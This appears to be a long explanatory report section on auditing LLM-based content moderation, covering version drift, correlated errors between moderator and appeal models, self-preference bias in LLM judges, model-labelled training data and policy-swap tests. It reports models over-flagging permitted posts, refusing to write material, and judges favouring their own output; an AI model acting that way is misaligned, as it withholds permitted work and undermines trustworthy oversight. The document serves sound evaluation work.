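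Policy-as-prompt doesn't need labels, but its verdicts can still drift from the rules. An engineer may shorten a policy to save money, and a moderator may add a sentence after a week of heavy spam. Either edit can change which posts the model flags, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that people track versions of prompts no more carefully than Google tracked versions of Perspective. At Meta, a model given the public rules and a reviewer using the detailed internal ones could disagree about a post even if each followed their text exactly.

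A platform can look for this kind of drift by asking people to apply the full policy to a sample of posts without seeing the prompt. Where their verdicts differ from the model's, someone checks whether the model followed its prompt. If it did, the platform should correct the prompt before looking for a fault in the model.

### The retirement of Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026. At its peak, Perspective processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times used it in their comment sections. Jigsaw wrote in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that demand for a separate tool of this kind had fallen and that it would not directly help users move to another. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore old texts to check earlier results, so Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million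 texts from 77 datasets.

The forum software Discourse offers a Perspective plugin that flags posts above a chosen toxicity score. Its documentation gives the example of a man affectionately telling a friend he loves him, with a swear word in the middle. The standard Perspective model flags this message at the default threshold, but a version trained on severe toxicity does not. In the discussion below the documentation, commenters direct users to general language models that can follow each community's own instructions.

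A forum that makes this move has to replace a numerical threshold with a written rule. No sentence means exactly "flag anything above 0.9", so the forum has to decide, perhaps for the first time, whether to allow friendly swearing. The new model may also not be good enough. One forum owner complained that Gemini Flash 2.0 did not work for his community and was advised to try a newer version.

The other replacements have drawbacks too. OpenAI's guard model is free, but its name isn't tied to a fixed version. Detoxify, an open classifier, can stay fixed because anyone can keep a copy. But it was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and its makers warn that it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier both has properly recorded versions and states clearly what it measures.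 That seems too harsh on open guard models, since a platform can keep a downloaded copy and record every version of its own prompt.

Leaving Perspective changes the model, the wording of the policy and the threshold at once. If a platform switches overnight and its flag rate doubles, it cannot tell which change caused it. While Perspective is still running, a platform can run the same posts through both systems and have people review the posts where the two disagree.

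### New slang and old tests

Users change their language to follow fashion or to avoid moderation, for example by writing "unalive" instead of "kill". A model that doesn't know the new word may miss a threat that contains it. An existing word can also become a slur, and the reference labels on old posts that contain it are then wrong.

Testing a model on a fixed set of old posts cannot reveal that it is missing new slang. The platform has to regularly label new posts chosen at random, because a sample of flagged posts leaves out everything the model missed. This takes a lot of work when violations are rare. ModerationBench's 1,000 random Bluesky posts included only about 27 violations. If a model caught 20 out of 27 in one month's sample and 17 in the next, the difference could easily be due to chance.

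Google had good reason to retrain Perspective as new slurs and coded language appeared, but users could not tell when Google had retrained it or keep the old version for comparison.

### Judging 2,000 posts before and after an update

Suppose a platform keeps 2,000 posts and has its moderator model classify them under the same policy before and after a model update. The old version flags 200. The new version flags 60 posts that the old one permitted and permits 20 that the old one flagged.

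| | New version: violating | New version: permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version: violating** | 180 | 20 |
| **Old version: permitted** | 60 | 1,740 |

The flag rate rises by only two percentage points, from 10% (200 of 2,000) to 12% (240 of 2,000), because the 20 cleared posts cancel out 20 of the 60 newly flagged ones. But 80 verdicts have changed, which is 4% of the total. If live traffic resembled this set, about 40,000 verdicts a day would change on a platform with a million daily posts.

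McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether the model has become stricter or more lenient overall. It ignores the 1,920 posts whose verdicts stayed the same. If the update had not changed the model's overall strictness, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, so about 40 posts would be newly flagged and 40 newly cleared. The test measures how far the real numbers are from an even split:

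(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a result of 20 less than once in 100,000 times, so the new version is almost certainly stricter on posts like these.

However, the test can miss a large change. If the update had newly flagged 40 posts and cleared 40 others, the test result would be zero because the flag rate would not have moved, but 4% of verdicts would still have changed. The platform should therefore report both the test result and the share of verdicts that changed. It should also run the old version twice, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same post without any update. If 50 verdicts change between those two runs, many of the 80 changes seen after the update are probably ordinary inconsistency.

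Neither number shows whether the update made the model better. People have to review the 80 changed posts to find out. If they agree with 45 of the new flags and 15 of the new clearances, the update corrected 60 verdicts and introduced 20 errors. The model would then be both stricter and more accurate.

### Ways to limit drift and what they cost

A platform can prevent surprise model updates by using a fixed version, although the vendor of a commercial model can still change the filters or retire that version. A downloaded open model gives more certainty, but the platform has to run it on its own or rented chips. The longer a platform keeps the same model, the more new slang the model may miss.

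The platform can also keep a regression set, a fixed collection of posts to judge again after every change. Judging 2,000 posts with Gemini 3.5 Flash would cost around $20. Labelling them costs far more, and people have to relabel the affected posts whenever the rules change. The platform also needs to run the set on a schedule, because the developer may upgrade the model behind a floating name without warning.

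Change notices take little effort for the platform but can create difficulties for the developer. In the statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and produce few false positives. Anthropic still decided that it had been wrong to hide the restriction. A platform cannot test for a filter it doesn't know about, but even a clear notice does not let it predict which of its own verdicts will change.

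Keeping records takes the least work of these measures. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, the test software that Hartmann and colleagues recommend as an example, gives every task a version number and records the date and reason for each major change. A platform could do the same for its policy and prompts, and store the version numbers with each verdict, along with the date, the threshold and the model's name. If the platform uses a floating name for the model, the date may be the only clue to which model gave the verdict.

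## How do errors compound when models check other models?

How much errors compound depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. When any one of several models can block a text, each model adds the wrongful blocks that the others didn't make. When a second model reviews the first one's decisions, it corrects only the mistakes it doesn't share. Language models share mistakes far more often than chance would predict, but a second model still catches many of the first one's mistakes.

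### Four filters in a row

Suppose a man recovering from an eating disorder asks a chatbot to help him write a post for a support group. His request goes through the chatbot's input filter, and the reply goes through its output filter. The post then goes through the platform's automatic screen and its moderator model. If each of the four filters independently blocks 2% of permitted text by mistake, 0.98⁴, or about 92.2%, of permitted text gets past all of them, and about 7.8% is wrongly blocked.

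This calculation assumes that the filters' errors are independent, so a text that one filter wrongly blocks is no more likely than any other to be wrongly blocked by the next. If all four wrongly block exactly the same texts, the total stays at 2%. With independent errors, the chatbot's developer and the platform would each measure about 4% for their own two filters, and neither would see the combined 7.8%.

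A series of filters is less restrictive when the filters share errors, but it also misses more real violations. If each of four filters misses 30% of violating texts, together they miss less than 1% (0.3⁴) if their errors are independent and 30% if their errors are identical.

### An appeal to a second model

In an appeal, a wrong removal stands only if the second model makes the same mistake as the first. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67 on random Bluesky posts, 2.7% of which broke the rules.

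Out of 100,000 such posts, 2,700 would break the rules and 97,300 would be permitted. The model would find 67% of the violating posts, or about 1,810. Since these correct flags make up 55% of all its flags, it would also wrongly flag about 1,480 permitted posts, a false-positive rate of about 1.5%.

Suppose all 1,480 authors appeal to a second model with the same false-positive rate, p. The chance that both models wrongly flag a permitted post is:

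P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. The term p² is the chance that both models err by coincidence, and the other term adds the mistakes they share. Multiplying the result by 97,300 gives the number of wrong removals that survive the appeal. The last column of the table assumes that the users who wrote the 1,810 violating posts appeal too, and that the second model has the same recall and correlation on those posts.

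| Correlation between errors | Wrong removals that survive | Violating posts restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 22 | about 600 |
| 0.5 | about 750 | about 300 |
| 1 | 1,480 | 0 |

On appeal, a second model whose errors are independent of the first model's corrects almost every wrong removal, but it also restores a third of the posts that the first model was right to remove. A second model with identical errors upholds every removal.

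The benchmark's random sample had only 27 violating posts, and Gemini wrongly flagged about 15 permitted ones, so the true false-positive rate in this example could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 2.5%. The effect of correlation depends less on this rate, because when errors are this rare, the share of wrong removals that survive the second check is almost equal to the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, about half survive.

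An appeal can also give the second model information the first one lacked. If a model removes the woman's screenshot of a threat because of the threatening words, another model that sees only the screenshot may well do the same. But if she can add that a stranger sent her the message, the second model has a reason to decide differently.

### Shared mistakes across language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. A platform that upgrades both its moderator and its appeals model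 may therefore get fewer errors overall, but the two models may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

The 60% figure doesn't translate directly to moderation, because when the only possible verdicts are "violating" and "permitted", two models that are both wrong about a post always agree. The relevant measure for an appeal is how often both models are wrong about the same post.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that kind of overlap for nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

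independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

This formula never gives a panel of similar judges more than 1/φ votes, or about 2.6, however many judges it has. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

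In the appeal example, a correlation of 0.39 would leave about 590 of the 1,480 wrong removals in place. But the correlation may differ for rare errors on ordinary posts, since Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time on a set with many ambiguous sentences.

#### Models from different companies

Choosing a second model from another company may do little to reduce the errors that both models make. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested how 15 open models judged whether claims were true, mostly by reading the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one method of reading it, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another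 method, the different-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs.

Their results are less discouraging for appeals than they look. If two models accept the same 9% of false claims, each must wrongly accept at least 9%, and at such rates they often err together by coincidence. At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, correlation accounts for nearly all the shared errors, so lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the surviving wrong removals from about 550 to 400.

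#### Evidence from hate speech

There is less evidence from moderation itself. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports strong agreement between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 on posts Bluesky had moderated (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but that figure includes both shared correct verdicts and shared mistakes.

If two models' error rates on the same posts add up to more than 100%, the models must share some errors. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model labelled 60.4% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech and a Qwen model labelled 53.3%. These rates add up to 113.7%, so at least 13.7% of the tweets must have been mislabelled by both models. An appeal from one model to the other would fail for all of those tweets.

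Models can also make the same mistakes on a particular subject. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants, each in two set-ups. On comments about border control, all four set-ups flagged hostility at rates 45 to 63 percentage points higher than people did. The researchers think the models reacted to words about borders combined with a negative tone, whatever position the comment took. If a comment criticising border policy were wrongly removed, an appeal to either model would probably fail.

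Some of the overlap in models' errors comes from posts that people also disagree about. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that models made most of their errors on comments that had divided the three human annotators. On those comments, the models disagreed with the majority label 30–45% of the time, and a randomly chosen annotator would disagree with it a third of the time. Many of these "errors" are reasonable readings of a disputed comment, and checking them with a different model will not settle which reading is right.

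### Do judges favour their own output?

A model may also be lenient towards text it wrote. People write most posts, so this matters mainly when a platform's model checks replies from the platform's own chatbot or when users post AI-written text. It could also matter in an appeal if the model reviewing the appeal reads the first model's explanation.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 language models as judges, using yes-or-no criteria that software can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas. When answers failed a criterion, some judges were about 50% more likely to pass their own answers than those of unrelated models. The difference was statistically clear for only two judges, but on programming tasks it was clear for most. When code failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own code as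 other models' code. But it judged 97% of all the programming criteria correctly, so it rarely passed failed code.

When a model judge prefers its own wrong answer, the main cause may be the difficulty of the question rather than favouritism. A model usually finds the questions it gets wrong hard, so it will also struggle to judge other answers to them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier experiments but replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's. The judges often chose that one too. On average, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues report that their own results held up when they controlled for difficulty, so some real self-preference probably remains.

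Removing the author's name from a text does little to stop a model from favoring its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced this effect by about 8%, though the researchers had expected it to grow.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) tests a task closer to moderation. GPT-4o mini judged whether chatbots acting as counsellors had harmed their clients, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the same replies. The two judges agreed on 60% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 62% from Gemini 2.5, which gives no sign that either favoured models from its own family. But they agreed only about half the time for most of the eight counsellors, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest bias.

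For the person appealing, it makes little difference whether the second model favours its own family or shares that family's errors. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared wrong answers as correct. A platform can reduce the risk of favouritism by hiding the first model's verdict and explanation from the second, but the two may still misread the post in the same way.

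### Model verdicts as training labels

When a platform trains a small classifier on a large model's decisions, it may use the classifier to select which posts people review. A developer can also use such a classifier to remove text from the training data of its next general model, which may then label more posts.

Training a small classifier on a language model's labels can bring the model developer's output rules into a platform's enforcement without anyone noticing. Suppose an adult site has a model label its stories, and the model's training makes it flag explicit ones that the site allows. The classifier then learns that explicit stories are violations. It never refuses a task and comes with no usage policy, so the site's engineers have little reason to suspect that it is applying the developer's rules.

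The choice of labelling model can greatly change how many hateful examples a classifier is trained on. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), four open models labelled the same 240,647 texts. Llama 3.1 8B classed 0.19% of them as hateful and Gemma 2 9B classed 6.03%. A classifier's training set would contain about 460 hateful examples if it used Llama's labels and about 14,500 if it used Gemma's.

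Some of this variation may come from safety training. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues, cites a 2025 study by Zhang in which Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too much text as abusive, while Flan-T5 and OPT-IML labelled too little. Zhang attributed the over-labelling to safety training, but the four models differ in other ways too.

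Output rules can also change the training text. Kath and colleagues describe a study in which models explained why posts were harmful but left out the toxic expressions a classifier needed to learn from. In another, some models refused to write certain kinds of abuse for a training set. A classifier trained on the remaining text would have fewer examples of the worst material.

#### An experiment with German TikTok comments

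To compare model labels with human ones, Hakimi and colleagues trained four small classifiers, once on 3,800 comments that people had labelled for $316 and once on 24,774 that GPT-5.2 had labelled for $28. Three of the four performed better with the GPT labels. One of these reached an average F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.73 with the human labels.

Classifiers trained on human or GPT-5.2 labels made about two false alarms for every missed violation, while those trained on Qwen 3.5 labels made about three. The prompt also affected how many comments GPT-5.2 flagged. The model flagged 30% when it answered a single question about hostility, but 22%, close to the human rate, when it first had to decide whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration.

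The classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on human labels had a confidence above 90% in 2–14% of their errors. The range was 11–30% with GPT-5.2 labels and 21–39% with Qwen labels. Many platforms could miss these errors, because it is common to send human reviewers only the posts on which a classifier is unsure.

The study itself relied on one model to check another. Llama 3.3 70B selected the comments about immigration from a much larger collection. The researchers then had GPT-5.2 read 500 of the comments Llama had rejected, and it found none that mentioned immigration. They acknowledge that a human check would be stronger, since GPT-5.2 could have missed the same comments as Llama.

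#### When a classifier improves on its teacher

A classifier can outperform the models that labelled its training data. Kath and colleagues describe a study of media bias in which classifiers trained on the majority vote of three models scored 5–9% higher than those models did.

A classifier can learn the right rule from a model's labels even if the model mislabels one friendly post in ten, as long as the errors are random, because the other nine labels are correct. But if the model wrongly labels nearly every comment about border control as a violation, the classifier learns to do the same, and more labels from the same model will only reinforce the mistake.

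The later steps of the loop are largely untested. If a filter removes friendly uses of a slur from training data, the next general model will be trained mostly on abusive uses of the word and may become more likely to flag it. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tracked an error from one general model to the next or separated the effect of a developer's output rules from the labelling model's other tendencies.

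### Guard models and synthetic tests

Guard models from different makers may share errors because their training data came from the same source. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that some guard models rely on synthetic training data from commercial models such as GPT-4. Two guards trained on GPT-4's output could both repeat its mistakes.

Testing moderation models on synthetic examples can hide their errors. In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard averaged an F1 of 0.92 on hate-speech examples written by a GPT model, but scored only 0.77 and 0.74 on posts that people had written and labelled. They also trained a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 on a tenth of the synthetic examples. It did about as well as the established guards on the rest, which suggests that the examples follow patterns a model can learn easily.

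Part of the gap comes from the human labels, which the researchers combined from ten older datasets with different definitions. For example, they counted the post "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" as unsafe. OpenAI's service and Llama Guard both classified it as safe, which seems right, but the test scored that as an error.

Researchers sometimes use a model to produce the reference labels against which moderators are scored. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used a model to label AI-written texts because there were too many for people to label. On texts that already had human labels, the model agreed with people 86% of the time. It was more often too strict than too lenient, calling 748 non-hateful texts hateful and missing 270 hateful ones. A moderator that is too strict in the same way would score well against such labels, and one that agreed with people would lose points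 on the texts the model got wrong.

### The case for testing the whole chain

Testing each model separately cannot show how their errors combine. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that evaluators should also study how the parts of an AI system affect each other, which they call the cascade. One part can amplify, weaken or cancel out another's effect. Different companies usually control different parts, so nobody sees the whole system. An outside auditor may see a moderation service as a single product, while its provider sees a model, several filters and a queue for human review.

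In one paper's invented example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system retrieves earlier messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the situation as a mental health crisis. The chatbot responds to the supposed crisis, and the company ends up with a formal report about someone who was briefly stressed. Each part may have worked as designed. The paper doesn't measure how often such chains occur.

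In the appeal calculation, two models with the same false-positive rate can leave anywhere from 22 to 1,480 wrong removals in place, depending on how many errors they share. Testing each model separately would not show where in that range the number falls, so the platform has to run both on the same posts and count the shared errors.

Neumann and Singh argue that checking only the final decisions shows that something went wrong but not where. If the man's support-group post never appears, a platform that checks only its own decisions won't learn that the chatbot's filter blocked his draft. Tracing every interaction would be expensive, and some parts of the system belong to companies that won't share their records. Recording each model's decision on a sample of posts is a more realistic start.

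Shared errors are hard to count without human labels, but Gorbett and colleagues detected some by asking models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. A platform could similarly ask two moderator models whether a post breaks a rule and, in a separate request, whether the rule permits it. This method cannot find consistent mistakes, such as when both models call a friendly post hateful and deny that it is permitted.

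### When a second check works

A second model can help a lot even if it shares many of the first one's errors. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, it would catch about 890 of the 1,480 wrong removals. Using several judges can also reduce self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five models from different families, the bias fell but didn't disappear.

A lenient model may be the best choice to review a strict model's flags. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave moderator models the same 1,400 or so items from seven safety tests. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10%. Even if Llama had flagged every harmless item that OLMo did, OLMo would clear at least 88% of Llama's wrong flags on appeal. But OLMo also missed 54% of the harmful items, so it would restore at least half of those that Llama had caught.

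People can settle the cases on which models disagree. In the appeal example with a correlation of 0.39, the second model would reject about 1,250 of the 3,290 flags, including about 360 that were correct. If people reviewed only those 1,250 and decided them all correctly, every violating post the first model had found would stay removed. Precision would rise from 55% to about 75%, and people would review less than half of the flags. They would not see the remaining 590 wrong removals, because both models had agreed on them.

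Platforms can also use confidence scores to choose posts for review. Hu found that when the items a model was least confident about were sent to people, the error rate on the remaining items fell for every model, though much more for some than for others. This works less well for errors that a model makes with high confidence. Hakimi and colleagues' classifiers made more of these errors when they were trained on model labels. A platform therefore also needs people to review a random sample of confident verdicts.

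People share mistakes too, but less than models do. On Kohli's measure of independent votes, human annotators scored 4.0 to 5.8 and the nine models scored 2.2 to 2.5. Human review is least decisive on disputed posts, where the decision may depend on which reviewer is on duty. For those posts, asking several people helps a platform more than adding another model.

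## How can the two sets of rules be audited together?

An auditor can have a model judge the same posts under the platform's rules and under the model developer's rules, then compare the verdicts with human labels and with what the model itself will write. This helps separate mistakes that follow the developer's rules from mistakes caused by an unclear platform policy. The auditor can then replace the platform's policy with its opposite to see how much the policy controls the verdicts.

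A platform can run these tests on its own system. Outsiders can run them on any model they can buy or download, but usually without the prompt the platform uses, so their results may not apply to the platform's system.

### Four results for each post

The auditor needs four results for each post:

- the human label: whether people applying the platform's rules call the post violating or permitted
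- the platform verdict: the model's answer when it is given the platform's rules
- the developer verdict: the model's answer when it is given its developer's published rules and asked whether a chatbot may write this text
- the writing test: whether the model writes comparable text on request

Each request to the model should be a separate conversation, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. The developer verdict and the writing test resemble SpecEval, in which Ahmed and colleagues had models judge their own answers under their developers' rules. The human label and the platform verdict add the platform's side.

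The question about the developer's rules has to include the context. For example, OpenAI allows erotica in some settings, so whether a chatbot may write an explicit story depends on who is asking and where. The answer also shows only how the model interprets the published rules, which may leave out things it learned in training.

For the writing test, the auditor asks the model to write something new of the same kind, such as an explicit scene of similar length and tone. Human reviewers then sort the replies into full answers, softened answers and refusals. The auditor should skip this test for sexual content involving minors, weapons instructions and anything else that would be illegal or dangerous to produce.

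| Human label | Platform verdict | Developer verdict | Writes it? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Permitted | Violating | No | The model keeps the two sets of rules apart |
| Permitted | Violating | Violating | No | The developer's rules may be overriding the platform's |
| Violating | Permitted | Permitted | Yes | The developer's more lenient rules may be overriding the platform's |
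| Permitted | Violating | Permitted | Yes | The policy is unclear, or the model misread the post |
| Violating | Violating | Violating | Yes | The model writes what it judges to be forbidden |
| Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | No | The model refuses to write what it judges to be allowed |
| Violating | Violating | Violating | No | Unknown, because both sets of rules give this verdict |

Suppose a model flags the woman's screenshot of a threat, but people label it as permitted. If the model also says a chatbot may reproduce a threat for someone who received one, and reproduces one when asked, its developer's rules probably didn't cause the mistake. The platform should first check whether its policy exempts people who share threats to warn others.

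A single post is weak evidence. A model might flag an explicit story because of its developer's rules or because it associates crude words with violations, and the four results would look the same in either case. The auditor therefore has to count how often each pattern of results appears across hundreds of posts, then change the policy to see which verdicts change.

### The policy-swap test

In a policy-swap test, a model judges the same posts under two policies that require opposite verdicts. For example, an adult fiction site might permit explicit stories but ban medical questions because nobody there is qualified to answer them, while a sexual health forum might permit the questions but ban the stories. The auditor collects 200 stories and 200 questions, and the model judges all 400 under each policy.

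| | Verdict changes | Violating both times | Permitted both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 explicit stories | 132 | 62 | 6 |
| 200 medical questions | 168 | 9 | 23 |
| Total | 300 | 71 | 29 |

Every verdict should change, so steerability is the share that did:

steerability = 300 / 400 = 75%

The margin of error depends on the number of posts. At the usual 95% level, it is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) ≈ 0.042

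The model's steerability on posts like these is therefore 75%, plus or minus about 4 points. The auditor also has to check that the 300 verdicts changed in the right direction, since a model that mixed up the two policies would change its verdicts too. This example assumes that all 300 are right under both policies.

Each of the 100 unchanged verdicts is right under one policy and wrong under the other. The developer in this example discourages erotica and allows medical information, so 85 of the verdicts match its rules (62 stories flagged both times and 23 questions permitted both times). If the unchanged verdicts were unrelated to the developer's rules, about 50 would match, and chance would almost never produce 85, so the model's errors tend to follow the developer's rules.

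Using two kinds of post also helps rule out the possibility that the model is simply strict about all sexual content. A model that flagged anything sexual would keep labelling the questions "violating" as well as the stories, but this one did so for only nine questions.

Testing under only one policy could hide the problem. Under the health forum's policy, the model makes only 15 mistakes and is 96% accurate, because that policy agrees with the developer's rules. Under the adult site's policy, it makes the other 85 mistakes and is 79% accurate. An adult site that relied on the 96% figure would expect far fewer mistakes than it would get.

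The direction of the errors still doesn't prove their cause. Many people and websites treat erotica more cautiously than medical questions, so the model could have learned the same pattern from ordinary text. Identifying the cause would require comparing two copies of a model that differ in their training on the developer's rules.

### A control the developer doesn't regulate

A model might change only 75% of its verdicts because it follows any written policy poorly. To check, the auditor needs a second pair of policies that differ on something the developer does not regulate. For example, a football forum might ban posts about cricket, while a cricket forum bans posts about football. These policies should be about as long as those in the main test and in the same format, and the posts should be about as hard to classify.

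If the model changes 392 of 400 verdicts in this control, its steerability is 98%, compared with about 75% in the main test. The 23-point gap, with a margin of about 4.5 points, then comes from the subject of the main test rather than a general failure to follow instructions. If steerability is also about 75% in the control, the auditor should look for a problem with the prompt or the model before attributing the result to the developer's rules.

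*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control. It tested 13 models, three of them trained specifically to judge safety, under a policy that treated only mentions of ball sports as unsafe. Most of the models judged every sports item correctly. But on ordinary harmful requests, which this policy allows, the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got 15–45% wrong. The safety models Llama Guard and Nemotron also did poorly.

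A good control should include some posts that the developer discourages but both control policies permit, such as an explicit story set at a football match. If the control included only sports posts that the developer doesn't discourage, a model could look more obedient than it is.

### Results from published policy swaps

Alloula and colleagues also changed policies on subjects that developers do regulate. One new policy allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. Another banned even neutral information about five sensitive subjects, so a question about where to find help with self-harm counted as unsafe. On requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new policies required them to change more than 15%.

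The models were about as accurate with no policy as with the researchers' original policy. That policy was close to what the models already labeled unsafe, so testing with it alone couldn't show whether they were following it.

The researchers then kept the rules the same but asked the models to answer "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". Steerability more than doubled, so the models must have understood many of the rules they had failed to apply. An auditor can use the same comparison to tell a model that misunderstands a policy from one that understands it but doesn't follow it.

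That result also suggests that the 5% figure may be too pessimistic for moderation. Calling a mention of self-harm "safe" conflicts with the ordinary meaning of the word, whereas a model moderating a forum only has to judge whether a post breaks the forum's rules. The researchers tested requests to chatbots, not users' posts, and their average mixes stricter and looser rules, so it doesn't show how often a model would permit what its developer discourages.

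In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found much larger changes. They had models judge records of AI agents' actions, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one covering the same risks. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32% of its verdicts and DeepSeek V3.2 changed 71%, all from unsafe to safe. The researchers did not specify how many verdicts should change, so 71% could be too many.

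The studies' results may differ because Weng and colleagues asked for more or less tolerance of the same risks, while Alloula and colleagues changed which subjects counted as unsafe. If so, a platform could more easily make a model somewhat more lenient than make it permit a whole category it has learned to avoid.

### Repeated runs and reworded policies

Language models can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times with the randomness setting at zero. The share of verdicts that differed between runs ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini.

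They also reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three people confirmed for every new version. They subtracted the ordinary inconsistency from the result:

effect of rewording = verdicts changed after rewording − verdicts changed when rerun

GPT-5.4 mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewording, but nearly all of that was ordinary inconsistency between identical runs. DeepSeek V3.2 was much more sensitive to one edit, with 9.1% of its verdicts changing beyond what reruns changed when the exceptions moved from the middle of the policy to a section at the front. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no extra changes from rewording, although 6.3% of its verdicts varied between identical runs.

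These results depend on the policy. GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected of the four smaller models by rewording one policy and the most affected by rewording another. A platform therefore needs to test its own policy instead of relying on a model's published score.

The order of the possible answers can change the results. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama 3.1 8B's false-positive rate on one safety test fell from 97% to 33%. On another test, Gemma 2 9B went from mostly flagging too much to mostly missing violations. An auditor who used only one version of the prompt could have mistaken either result for a stable tendency of the model.

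For a policy swap, the auditor should run each prompt at least three times, with two wordings and both orders of answers. Repeated runs make the verdict on each post more reliable, but running 400 posts five times still gives a margin of error based on 400 posts, not 2,000.

### Finding enough rare violations

A policy-swap test needs posts on which the two policies require different verdicts, because most random posts are harmless under almost any policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested models on random Bluesky posts under increasingly detailed versions of a policy. Gemma 4 kept the same verdict on 95% of the posts and Qwen 3.5 on 96%, but that stability doesn't show whether either model would follow an opposite policy.

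Random posts are still needed to estimate how often the model errs in normal use, but few of them break the rules. Gemini found about 18 of the 27 violating posts in the random Bluesky sample, so its recall of 67% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 340 violating posts. If 2.7% of posts break the rules, people would have to label about 12,600 random posts to find that many.

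The auditor can save work by sampling flagged and unflagged posts separately. Suppose a model flags 3,000 of 100,000 posts. People label 500 of the flagged posts and find 300 violations, or 60%. They label 1,000 of the other posts and find 10 violations, or 1%. Scaled up to all the posts, the model caught about 1,800 violations and missed about 970:

recall = 1,800 / (1,800 + 970) ≈ 65%

Recall would appear to be 97% (300 of 310) if the auditor didn't scale the sample counts up to all posts, because there were 32 times as many unflagged posts as flagged ones but the auditor labelled only twice as many.

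The 65% recall estimate is rough, because ten violations in 1,000 posts are consistent with a true rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%, which would put recall between 50% and 79%. Labeling more unflagged posts would help most, especially posts that resemble known violations. The auditor has to record each post's chance of being sampled so that the results can be scaled up correctly.

### Posts without a verdict

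An auditor should record refusals, blocked posts and unreadable answers as separate results. Suppose the model had refused to answer under one of the policies for 20 of the 100 posts that didn't change in the policy swap. Deleting those 20 posts would raise steerability from 75% to 79% (300 of 380). If the model had refused mostly on explicit stories, deleting them would also hide the posts on which the adult site most needed an answer.

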